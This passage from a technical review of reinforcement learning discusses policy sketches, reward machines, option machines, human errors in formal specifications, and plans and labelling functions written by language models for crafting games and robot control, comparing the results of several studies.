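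Potential-based shaping has the same limitation because it preserves the faulty ranking. To rule out the fence, the designer has to change what counts as success. The reward machine does this by giving reward only after the agent has picked up wood and used the toolshed, although its definition can also be faulty, as in the stick example.

The choice between a sketch and potential-based shaping depends on how hard the steps are to detect. Detecting them is easy in the crafting world, so a designer can add safe shaping with almost no work and without ruling out any policies. For a robot with a camera, detecting the steps may take far more work than writing them down. A sketch is most useful in that case, provided the designer has a reliable test of whether the task is finished.

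## What a sketch demands of its designer

A designer needs more than a test for success before a sketch can help. Andreas and colleagues claim that non-experts can easily write sketches, but they don't report testing this. Each sketch in their experiments looks easy to write, but their learner also depends on how the sketches and tasks fit together.

### What has to be in place

The learner makes six demands, and the crafting world meets all of them:

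| Demand | Example | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A vocabulary shared by tasks | "Get wood" has the same name in eight sketches | "Chop tree" in one sketch gets its own untrained subpolicy |
| Steps of useful size | "Get wood", not "make bed" or "move left" | The steps are too hard to discover or too specific to reuse |
| A workable order | Wood comes before the toolshed | The agent arrives with nothing to use |
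| Several related tasks | Planks and sticks both need wood | One subpolicy can do the whole task |
| Easy tasks to begin with | Four tasks have only two steps | The agent rarely sees a first reward |
| A success test for each task | A program checks the inventory for a plank | The agent has nothing to learn from |

To choose a vocabulary, the designer has to decide which behaviours count as the same. In the mazes of Andreas and colleagues, for example, "left" covers both open doors and doors that need a key, so its subpolicy has to fetch a key when the door is closed. If the agent couldn't sense keys and doors, one symbol might not be enough, so the designer needs to know something about what the agent observes.

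The steps in a sketch can be too large or too small. If the whole sketch for a bed is "make bed", the agent still has to find all four steps at once, which took 160,000 episodes on average in the earlier illustration. With "make plank, get grass, use workbench", it can learn the first symbol from the plank task, which takes about 400 episodes to complete once. But "make plank" includes collecting the wood, so learning it doesn't help the agent make a stick. If the steps are single moves, the sketch is correct for only one arrangement of the map.

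The need for easy, related tasks also creates extra work. Someone who only wants beds still has to set up tasks such as making planks and sticks, each with its own test. The three experiments by Andreas and colleagues have 44 tasks in total. In a simulator, one short program can check for any item or any goal square, so writing 44 tests takes little more work than writing one. For a household robot, "the table is set" and "the shirt is folded" would probably need separate detectors.

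### Steps that could come in any order

A sketch fixes one order even if the task allows others. If n steps are independent, the designer has to pick one of n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders:

| Independent steps | Possible orders (n!) | Possible sets of completed steps (2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 |
| 6 | 720 | 64 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 256 |

Any of these orders completes the task, but some take longer. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas et al., 2025) gives an example in which an agent has to bring two boxes to a station, one at a time. From its starting position, the agent needs 12 steps if it fetches box 1 first and 10 if it fetches box 2 first. With γ = 0.9, a sketch that puts box 1 first lowers the return from 0.39 to 0.31. If the boxes or the agent start in different places each time, no fixed order is always best, so the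 designer can't avoid this loss by choosing the order more carefully.

A *partial-order plan* lists the steps but specifies only the orderings that matter. To make an axe, the agent has to get wood, use the workbench and use the toolshed in that order, but it can get iron at any point before using the toolshed. That leaves three possible orders, and the agent can choose the shortest.

The designer has to know which steps are really independent. In the crafting world of Illanes and colleagues, a fixed order worked better than a partial one, perhaps because one step could accidentally undo another.

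Levina and colleagues address the problem with new kinds of reward machine. An ordinary machine needs at least one state for every set of completed steps, which is tedious to write and slow to learn from. In their version, the designer writes a small machine with a counter for the remaining boxes, and a program expands it. The agent learns one subpolicy per box, as a sketch learner would, and separately estimates how many steps remain from each stage u of the task:

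η(u) ← η(u) + α [K − η(u)]

K is the number of steps the agent took from that stage to the end. When the agent has a choice of boxes, it usually picks the one with the lowest estimate. The number of stages still grows quickly, but each stage needs only one number instead of a whole policy.

A subpolicy that finishes its step as fast as possible may leave the agent badly placed for the next one. In one test, the agent has to touch moving balls of certain colours, and it may need to slow down before one ball to be well placed for another. Levina and colleagues therefore reduce the reward for a step when the whole episode takes longer than the best so far. Without this adjustment, the agent settled on worse routes.

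Their method found the best policy for two and eight boxes on a ten-by-ten grid, while ordinary reward machines ran out of memory above five boxes. In a test with a simulated running robot, only their method visited four positions. However, it relies on a labelling function to detect when each step is complete, so a designer who has only bare symbols can't use it.

A designer could train an agent with sketches, then hide them and let the agent try other sequences of subtasks, as Andreas and colleagues did in their adaptation test. Since discounting favours shorter routes, the agent might find a better order than the one the designer chose, but the experiment measured only how often the agent succeeded.

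### Plans with gaps and mistakes

A poor order wastes a few steps, but a designer can also forget a step or misunderstand the task. *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity* (Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) is the most thorough study of such errors. In it, the designer writes a planning model that is wrong or incomplete.

In the paper's main example, a household robot has to reach a place behind a locked door. It needs to pick up the red key, recharge its battery at a dock, open the door and go through. The designer might not know that there are several keys, and so might write that any key will do. A designer who isn't a robotics expert might leave out the battery. The designer might also expect the door to stay open, when it closes automatically.

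Guan and colleagues ask how wrong a model can be and still help. They call it a *minimally viable task representation* if it meets two conditions:

1. The facts that the model gives as the goal are all true only in states where the real task is complete.
2. At least one possible run of the real environment reaches the goal and makes facts true in the order given by one of the model's plans.

A fact f comes before a fact g in a run if f is true in some state before the first state where g is true. The order matters only for facts that the plan makes true at different steps. The model mistakenly lists "door ajar" and "in the final room" as effects of the same action, but this is harmless because they don't have to be true at the same moment. The missing battery is also harmless, because a run that includes recharging still picks up a key, opens the door and enters the room in the right order.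 But a model that puts recharging after the door would fail the second condition, because the robot runs out of power before it gets there.

The definition doesn't require every plan to work, or even any action to be possible exactly as described, so the learner doesn't know which of the model's plans matches a successful run. Guan and colleagues solve this problem with *landmarks*, which are facts that every plan in the model has to make true. If the landmarks come in a certain order in every plan, they also come in that order in the plan that matches a successful run. For the robot, the landmarks are having a key, the door being open, and being in the final room, in that order.

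Reaching a landmark isn't enough, though, because the robot can open the door with a full battery or an empty one. The method therefore trains several policies, called skills, for each landmark and rewards them for reaching it in different ways. When skill z makes the landmark true in state s, its reward is

R = 1 + α log p(z | s)

Here p(z | s) is the probability that skill z was running, given that the agent ended in s. Suppose two skills open the door with an empty battery equally often. Then p is 0.5, and with α = 0.5 each skill gets a reward of about 0.65. If the second skill recharges first, it ends in a state that the other never reaches, so p is 1 and the reward rises to 1. With γ = 0.9, the second skill gains from this detour as long as it adds no more than four actions, and a larger α makes longer detours worthwhile. One of the skills can therefore learn to charge the battery even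 though the designer never mentioned it.

A higher-level learner then chooses one skill for each landmark and finds out by trial and error which combination reaches the goal. Guan and colleagues tested the method on four tasks:

| Task | What the designer gets wrong | What the agent does with one policy per landmark |
|---|---|---|
| Household, version 1 | Only one of the three keys fits | Picks up the nearest key, which is the wrong one |
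| Household, version 2 | The door is locked and the battery runs down | Opens the door without recharging |
| Making a ladder | It takes more than one piece of wood | Brings one piece to the workshop |
| Mario | The ladder breaks after one use, and there is a second, hidden key | Climbs down the ladder and ignores the hidden key |

The ladder task is a variation on the crafting world of Andreas and colleagues. The designer knows that the agent must process wood, make a plank and a stick, and combine them, but not how much wood this takes. The Mario task is a modified version of the game Montezuma's Revenge. To open the door, the agent must go down through a tube, collect both keys and come back up the ladder. An expert on the original game would know nothing about the tube or the fragile ladder, so the model leaves them out.

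The method with several skills solved all four tasks with high success rates over ten runs, while every other learner failed. One of these followed the model's plans and trained a policy for each action. In both household tasks, its plans required the robot to be in the final room with the door still open, which never happened. A learner with a single policy per landmark made the mistakes in the table. Potential-based shaping, with a potential equal to the number of landmarks reached, and ordinary Q-learning, with a reward only for the goal, also failed. When Guan and colleagues supplied accurate models, the plan-following learner and the one with a single policy per landmark succeeded every time, so the errors in the models must have caused their failures.

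The method counts any difference between two states as diversity, so in a detailed environment the agent could learn many skills that differ only in ways that don't matter, such as where a chair is. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this could make learning impractical, though they did get a 90% success rate on an image-based version of Mario by grouping similar images. A designer also can't check the second condition without already knowing a successful run, or at least the order it follows.

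The symbols in this study are grounded, meaning that a function detects whether each fact is true in a given state. The agent also gets a reward for each landmark. The experiments therefore test the effects of mistakes in plans, and the results don't transfer directly to sketches, where the symbols are also ungrounded.

Bare symbols may make some of these mistakes less harmful. Suppose the designer writes the sketch "get key, open door, go to destination" and rewards the robot only for arriving. A landmark learner picks up the wrong key because it gets a reward for any key. A sketch learner gets nothing for the wrong key, so it has to learn "get key" as finding the right one. Similarly, "open door" can come to include a visit to the charging dock, as "use bridge" came to include picking up the gold. But the agent has to find the right key, the dock and the door before it gets any reward,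 a problem landmarks are meant to solve.

An unnecessary step is probably worse for a sketch learner than a missing one. If the sketch for making a plank includes "get grass", the agent will tend to fetch grass, because the subpolicy for that step has to fetch it in other tasks. The agent could skip the step only if the subpolicy could detect from the state that grass wasn't needed.

### Instructions that don't define the task

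A designer may also know that the instructions are incomplete. In *Reinforcement Learning with Option Machines*, den Hengst, François-Lavet and colleagues use a pie recipe as an example. A cook can mix the ingredients until smooth, fill the pie plate and bake until golden, and still not make a good pie. The recipe still helps, because it shows which skills to use and when, and many recipes share the same skills.

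An option machine is a finite-state machine that takes events as input and outputs a set of permitted options. It permits only "mix" until an event detector reports that the mixture is smooth. Once the crust is golden, it permits both "make topping" and "pantry topping", and the agent chooses between them. Unlike a sketch, an option machine can contain loops. The agent learns from the task reward, and the designer can add a small shaping reward each time the machine moves to a new state.

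When several options are available, the agent can use a fixed ranking, choose the option with the highest estimated value ("greedy"), or keep its current option as long as the machine allows ("sticky"). Den Hengst and colleagues compared these rules with the sketch learner in the crafting world and the mazes. The crafting instructions fully define the tasks. In the mazes, the event detector detects that the agent is in a doorway but not which one, so an agent can follow the instructions and still end up in the wrong room. The table gives the average reward on whole tasks without further training, after each learner had practised either the options separately or a set of other tasks.

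| World | Earlier training | Sketch | Fixed | Greedy | Sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting | Separate options | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Crafting | Other tasks | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Maze | Separate options | 0.09 | 0.60 | – | – |
| Maze | Other tasks | 0.49 | 0.54 | – | – |

The option machine has a large advantage in crafting, where the event detector shows when each step is complete, while a sketch learner has to learn when to stop. But the 0.05 for sketches is hard to reconcile with the 77% success rate that Andreas and colleagues measured on new crafting tasks. The learning curves of den Hengst and colleagues end at about 1.5 million episodes, half as many as in the original experiment, so their sketch learner may not have finished training. In the mazes, where the sketch learner did learn from other tasks, it came close to the option machine.

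The second row also shows a drawback of leaving choices open. The agent earned 0.86 on new tasks with a fixed ranking, but at most 0.22 when it chose for itself. Den Hengst and colleagues explain that an option can learn to do part of a later option's work, which then interferes in a task that doesn't need that work. A fixed ranking divides the work the same way in every episode. A sketch's fixed order may therefore keep the meaning of each symbol more consistent, which would partly make up for the longer routes.

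The shaping reward helped in crafting but not in the mazes, where the agent can earn it by walking through the wrong door. Den Hengst and colleagues advise against such rewards when the instructions don't cover the whole task. A sketch avoids this problem because its steps carry no reward. The option machine adds a more flexible plan and a clear end to each step, but it needs a detector for every event.

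### How people handle formal specifications

No study seems to have measured how often people make mistakes in sketches, but several have tested people on temporal logic. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate between English and linear temporal logic. The students had taken a course that covered it, and the researchers had all used or studied it.

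| Group | Wrong answers when writing formulas | Wrong answers when reading them |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 47% | 24% |

The most common error in writing was to leave out "always". Suppose a train's door has to be closed whenever its engine is on. The correct formula is

□(engine_on → door_closed)

where □ means "always" and → means "if … then". Without the □, the formula applies only to the first moment, so the train could later drive with its door open. Every writing question received at least one answer with this kind of mistake. In a later paper, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues again found mistakes, even among experts.

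Checking a specification is also difficult. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people a map for a game of capture the flag and a set of rules in signal temporal logic, a related language that can also express times and distances. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could obey the rules. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing.

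Unfamiliar notation doesn't explain the result. Siu and colleagues also presented the rules as indented English text and as decision trees, and accuracy didn't differ significantly among the three formats, although participants preferred the text. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants usually approved the rules, even when the rules allowed a loss, perhaps because they stopped looking once they had found one winning plan.

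In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had some participants try out behaviours that the rules allowed, with or without feedback, before judging them. Overall accuracy was 65%, and neither exercise made a significant difference.

Sketches are probably easier to write than the results on writing temporal logic suggest. A sketch has no "always" or "until" to misplace, and its only rule is that the steps happen in order. Greenman and colleagues also found that some participants read "x and y" as "x, and y at the next moment", which is wrong in temporal logic but close to what a list of steps means. This mistake suggests that lists come naturally. Because sketches are so simple, however, the designer cannot use them to write a rule such as the one about the train's door.

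The results on checking are more worrying for sketches, because the English version was no easier to judge than the formulas. People seem to have trouble thinking of all the behaviour that a specification allows, and a sketch with unexplained symbols allows far more than a set of grounded rules. Someone who reads "get wood, use toolshed" will picture the intended behaviour and approve it. The sketch would not show that the agent has learned to collect the wood during the second step.

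A mistake in a sketch usually does less damage than one in a formula or a bonus, because it leaves the task reward unchanged. A formula with a missing "always" changes what counts as success, and a badly chosen bonus can do the same. If the sketch's order is unworkable, the agent will usually fail, and the designer can see this in the success rate, although perhaps only after millions of episodes.

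These studies therefore don't measure the mistakes most likely in sketches: inconsistent names, forgotten steps and false beliefs about the task. Researchers could test for these mistakes directly by giving non-experts the recipes of the crafting world, asking them to write the ten sketches, and training an agent on each person's version. This could also show which mistakes don't stop the agent from learning.

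## Plans written by language models

A designer can hand much of this work to a language model. In *SCALAR*, Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 write the plans for a crafting game, the accompanying code and all later corrections. Their experiments cost $2.83 in total.

The names in a plan also matter when a language model writes it. The sketch learner of Andreas and colleagues does equally well whether a step is called "get wood" or "1". A language model couldn't plan how to make a bed with steps named only 1 to 8, because it relies on what it has read about the things named, such as that wood comes from trees and people cut it with axes.

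### Knowing about wood and recognising it

A language model mostly learns from text how words relate to other words. Grounding relates words to the states of a particular environment, and these relations may not match the ones learned from text. In the crafting world of Andreas and colleagues, rope is made from grass at the toolshed. General knowledge can be enough to guess the grass, but English usage gives no reason to prefer the toolshed to the workbench or the factory.

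Zabounidis and colleagues found that GPT-5's plan set aside three pieces of iron for an iron pickaxe, as in Minecraft, although their game requires only one. Even a model with the right recipe would need a way to tell, from the numbers or pixels it receives, whether the agent is holding iron. Practice can correct the recipe only if something detects what happened in the game.

### Skills with conditions and effects

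The game is Craftax, which comes in two versions. In the simpler one, the agent explores a 64-by-64 map, has to eat, drink and sleep, and can mine a diamond after a chain of ten or more steps. The full version adds eight dungeon levels. To get from the first dungeon level to the second, the Gnomish Mines, the agent has to kill eight orcs.

GPT-5 reads the game's manual and writes a list of skills. For each skill, it states what the agent needs beforehand, what the skill produces and what it uses up. For example, making an iron pickaxe requires a table, a furnace, a stone pickaxe, two pieces of wood, one of iron and one of coal, and uses up one piece of each material. A filter then discards skills the agent cannot reach and skills that add nothing new. It kept eight of the 12 skills GPT-5 proposed for the diamond task. An ordinary planner puts the remaining skills in order by matching the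 effects of one with the requirements of another.

The agent learns the skills one at a time by reinforcement learning. To practise a new skill, it first runs the earlier ones until the conditions hold, and it moves on once the new skill succeeds 30% of the time. As in a sketch learner, each skill has its own policy (here with some shared layers), and a skill gets credit for rewards that arrive after it ends. The policy for collecting iron can therefore learn not to rush past a monster to the ore, since an agent with iron but almost no health does badly afterwards.

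Long plans leave little time to practise the last steps. Just reaching the dungeon takes about 500 actions. The method therefore saves the game when the conditions for a new skill first hold, and starts 90% of later episodes from that save. This raised the share of training spent on the skill being learned from almost nothing to more than 60% for the orcs and the mines.

When a skill first succeeds, GPT-5 compares its description of the skill with ten recordings of successful attempts. If it changes the description, the agent starts learning that skill again. The recordings have to cover the whole attempt. For example, if a pickaxe needs three pieces of iron and the plan supplies two, the agent will occasionally succeed because it finds a third piece nearby. GPT-5 could conclude that two were enough if it saw only the start and end. If a skill keeps failing, GPT-5 checks the failures for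 a missing condition.

In the plan for the diamond, these corrections reduced the wood from 19 pieces to nine, the stone from 11 to five and the iron from three to one. The table gives success rates in percent after a billion time steps, averaged over five runs. The top row shows the best result for each task among six learners without a plan.

| Method | Eat a plant | Collect a diamond | Enter the dungeon | Enter the mines |
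|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best learner without a plan | 55.3 | 46.9 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| SCALAR | 91.7 | 88.2 | 58.4 | 9.1 |
| Without saved games | 90.7 | 88.2 | 58.9 | 1.3 |
| Without saved games or corrections | 0.0 | 67.3 | 22.9 | 0.0 |

SCALAR had several advantages in the comparison with the top row. The learners without a plan got a reward for every achievement in the game, including ones that don't help with getting a diamond, such as making swords. SCALAR trained only the skills needed for its goal and had a separate reward for each. This focus also explains its poor result in the dungeon. The other learners earned rewards for fighting zombies, which prepared them well for the dungeon. SCALAR's plan didn't include fighting zombies because an agent can enter the dungeon without killing any.

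The last two rows show the effect of the corrections. A plan that required too much wood and stone wasted time, but it still produced more diamonds than any learner without a plan. Leaving out a requirement was much worse. A plant takes about 600 steps to ripen, and the manual omits the agent's need to keep itself alive in the meantime. Without corrections, the agent never ate a plant.

Zabounidis and colleagues also changed the game's recipes, so that a plan that had been right became wrong. The table shows how often the agent then collected a diamond, in percent:

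| Changed recipe | No plan | Old plan | Corrected plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Iron pickaxe needs two iron | 5.1 | 5.4 | 86.1 |
| Iron pickaxe needs two wood | 14.8 | 61.0 | 81.8 |
| Iron sword needs three iron | 3.1 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| Table needs three wood | 32.8 | 0.7 | 86.7 |

One missing piece of wood at the start of the plan made it far worse than no plan. A sketch is less prone to this mistake because "get wood" doesn't specify an amount. The learner would have to learn the right amount from the task reward, which is slower but can't go out of date in the same way.

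### Who checks that a step is finished

GPT-5 also writes the program that determines when a skill is complete. For collecting wood, the program checks whether the inventory holds the required number of pieces. For other skills, it checks the game's record of achievements or the distance to the nearest table or furnace. The researchers gave GPT-5 the names of all these variables.

The plan is therefore fully grounded, with a detector and a reward for every step. GPT-5, rather than a person, wrote the labelling function, but this was possible only because the game already keeps a labelled inventory. The results are good evidence for using plans written by language models, but they don't show that a learner can succeed with the names alone.

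Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) rely on the same kind of access in *ARM-FM*. They had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, write reward machines and labelling functions in Python. In one task, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The machine gives a reward of 0.2 for the key, 0.3 for the door and 1 for the goal, and subtracts 0.2 if the agent drops the key. The labelling function for the key looks up what the agent is carrying. On three harder tasks of this type, the agent earned almost the maximum reward. Ordinary deep Q-learning, a version with a curiosity bonus and a language model acting alone made no progress on them.

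This study also tests whether the names help the learner. GPT-4o or another model describes each stage of the machine in a phrase, and a network turns the phrase into a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. The agent receives the numbers for its current stage. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" therefore start out close together, whereas a sketch learner would give them two unrelated subpolicies. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained one agent on up to ten tasks at once:

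- With the phrases and the rewards for each stage, it did well even on ten tasks.
- With only the rewards, it learned several tasks but struggled, since it didn't know which stage it was in.
- With only the phrases, its performance fell quickly as the number of tasks grew.

The version with only the phrases is the closest of these experiments to a sketch with meaningful names, and it did badly. But it used one network for everything, like the joint learner that failed for Andreas and colleagues, so a separate subpolicy for each name might have done better.

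Meaningful names may matter less once the steps have detectors. In *SCOPE*, Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025) showed a language model 50 recordings of a text-based crafting game and asked it for two functions, one that splits a recording into subgoals and one that checks whether the agent has reached a subgoal. They didn't use the model again. They warn that the subgoals may be hard to interpret, but a small agent trained on them succeeded in 56% of games. An agent that consulted GPT-3.5 throughout succeeded in 52% and took 164 seconds per game, compared with three for the small agent.

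### Detecting steps from images

A model that can interpret images can replace the labelled inventory. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to write the reward machines and label the images. Gemma 4 wrote a machine equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 attempts, and the other six were malformed. But *RM-VLM* used the experts' machines to train the agents, so the experiments test the writing and the labelling separately.

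The model answers one question at a time, such as "Is the drawer open?", and the machine keeps track of what has already happened. Because the answers can be wrong, the agent keeps a probability for each stage of the machine instead of assuming it is in one particular stage. How far an answer shifts these probabilities depends on how accurate the model has been on that question. The model reported an unlocked drawer 98% of the time when the drawer was unlocked and about 1.4% of the time when it was locked, so one such report multiplies the odds that the drawer is unlocked by about 70. For a fully open window, the corresponding rates were 40% and 30%, so a report multiplies the odds by only 1.3. The model's answers about the window were right 59% of the time, less often than if it had always answered "no" (64%).

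The agents learned from recorded episodes. The table compares their success rates with those of agents whose reward came from a model that judged the whole task:

| Task | Model judges whole task | Steps, trusting every label | Steps, with probabilities | Steps, with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit three triangles in order | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Open the drawer and the window | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
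| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Close and lock the drawer and the window | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

Splitting the task into steps helped a great deal, partly because a single image doesn't show which triangles the agent has already visited. The task in the bottom row was the only one that required the model to recognise a closed drawer and window. Poor grounding reduced the agent's potential success on it by almost half, even though the plan was correct. The method also needs human labels, because Parac and colleagues estimated the model's error rates from a set of correctly labelled recordings.

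### A robot controller that reads the list

In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra controls a simulated two-armed robot directly, without a separate learner. It receives camera images and the robot's position readings, and outputs the next few positions for the arms and grippers.

Before its first attempt at a task, GPT-6-Astra uses one recorded demonstration to write an ordered list of stages. Each entry names an operation and the arm that performs it, and the list ends with a description of how the finished task looks. The list contains no coordinates, so it still applies when the objects are somewhere else. It resembles a sketch with longer names, but the controller can interpret those names. GPT-6-Astra doesn't need thousands of rewards to learn what "insert the peg" refers to, because it already connects the words with what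 the camera shows.

The list leaves out how to carry out each stage. The model therefore practises each task up to 15 times and after each attempt rewrites a set of notes on procedure, recovery from errors and how to tell when the task is finished. The notes then stay fixed for 510 test scenes covering 26 tasks. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Controller | All tasks | Short tasks | Long tasks | High-precision tasks |
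|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra with stage list | 46.7 | 73.2 | 27.3 | 11.3 |
| GPT-6-Astra with stage list and notes | 81.7 | 89.1 | 76.3 | 82.5 |
| Best policy trained on robot data | 61.4 | 68.6 | 56.1 | 36.3 |

The correct order of stages was not enough for long or delicate tasks. Yao and colleagues didn't test these tasks without the list of stages, so its effect is unknown. On a second benchmark, eight tasks had no demonstration and therefore no list. On those tasks, the model succeeded in 32.5% of practice scenes without notes and in 77.5% of test scenes with notes from practice, so such notes can make up for much of what a list would provide.

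How useful a stage list is also depends on the model using it. On 130 of the test scenes, GPT-6-Astra succeeded in 60.8% with a stage list alone, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 23.8% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 0.8%. Adding GPT-6-Astra's notes raised Gemini's success rate to 53.8% and DeepSeek's to 13.1%. The notes didn't help DeepSeek more partly because it often closed the gripper only to an object's measured width, which isn't tight enough to lift it. GPT-6-Astra routinely closes the gripper fully, so its notes never mentioned the need to do so.

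Reading the list at every step takes a lot of computation. Each success in the test scenes used an average of 2.76 million tokens (pieces of text or image), and the simulator paused while the model ran. A trained sketch learner only runs a small network.

### Errors that the model doesn't notice

Language models often write steps that a plan doesn't need. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) compares a model's plans for 20 small grid tasks with reference plans written by hand. The model's plans averaged eight steps, while the reference plans averaged about 3.6. On average, 5.3 of the model's steps matched nothing in the reference plan. That count is probably too high, since a step matched only if it contained at least half of the important words in a reference step. But many of the extra steps were instructions such as "Turn left to face the wall", which are too small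 to reuse.

Restricting the vocabulary helps with this problem. Parac and colleagues have the model write one set of symbols for all the tasks in an environment before it writes any machine. Zabounidis and colleagues require every condition to be something that another skill in the list produces. These rules keep the names consistent and the steps connected, but a plan that follows them can still require the wrong amount of a material, such as 19 pieces of wood.

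Wrong conditions are harder to catch because they usually sound reasonable. In *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Teng and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that checks its own plan tends to repeat its mistakes. They use separate models to write, criticize and revise a plan, and give these models a graph of the game's subgoals drawn from its documentation and source code.

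A language model can fail at planning even when it has a correct dependency graph. In one experiment in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025), a language model received the correct dependencies between items and only had to choose the action for obtaining each one. It never succeeded, even when it had a chance to correct itself, because it kept choosing wrong actions for items such as redstone. Methods that used no language model did better.

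A second model may not be an adequate check either. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used one model to criticise another's reward machines, but a person still had to step in for several tasks. One machine didn't cover the case where the agent drops a key, and another gave too few intermediate rewards. In the robot tasks, the rewards encouraged the agent to grasp an object and then leave it where it was. As printed, their machine for mining a diamond, which no person corrected, attaches the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to transitions that don't exist, so it would reward only wood. The agent did learn the whole sequence, so this may be a misprint.

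The most successful corrections came from comparing the plan with what happened in the environment, as in the tests with changed recipes. The model may not need feedback on whether it succeeded. Yao and colleagues repeated the practice on eight tasks without giving GPT-6-Astra the result of each attempt, so it had to infer success or failure from the images and its own commands. Its success rate during practice fell from 73.8% to 65.0%. On four of these tasks, they also compared the last five attempts with those of a model that had only the stage list. The success rates were 35% with the list alone, 80% with notes based on the model's own judgment and 95% with notes based on the true results. Self-assessment gave three quarters of the improvement on those tasks, but a designer who relied on it would still need another way to find out which attempts had failed.
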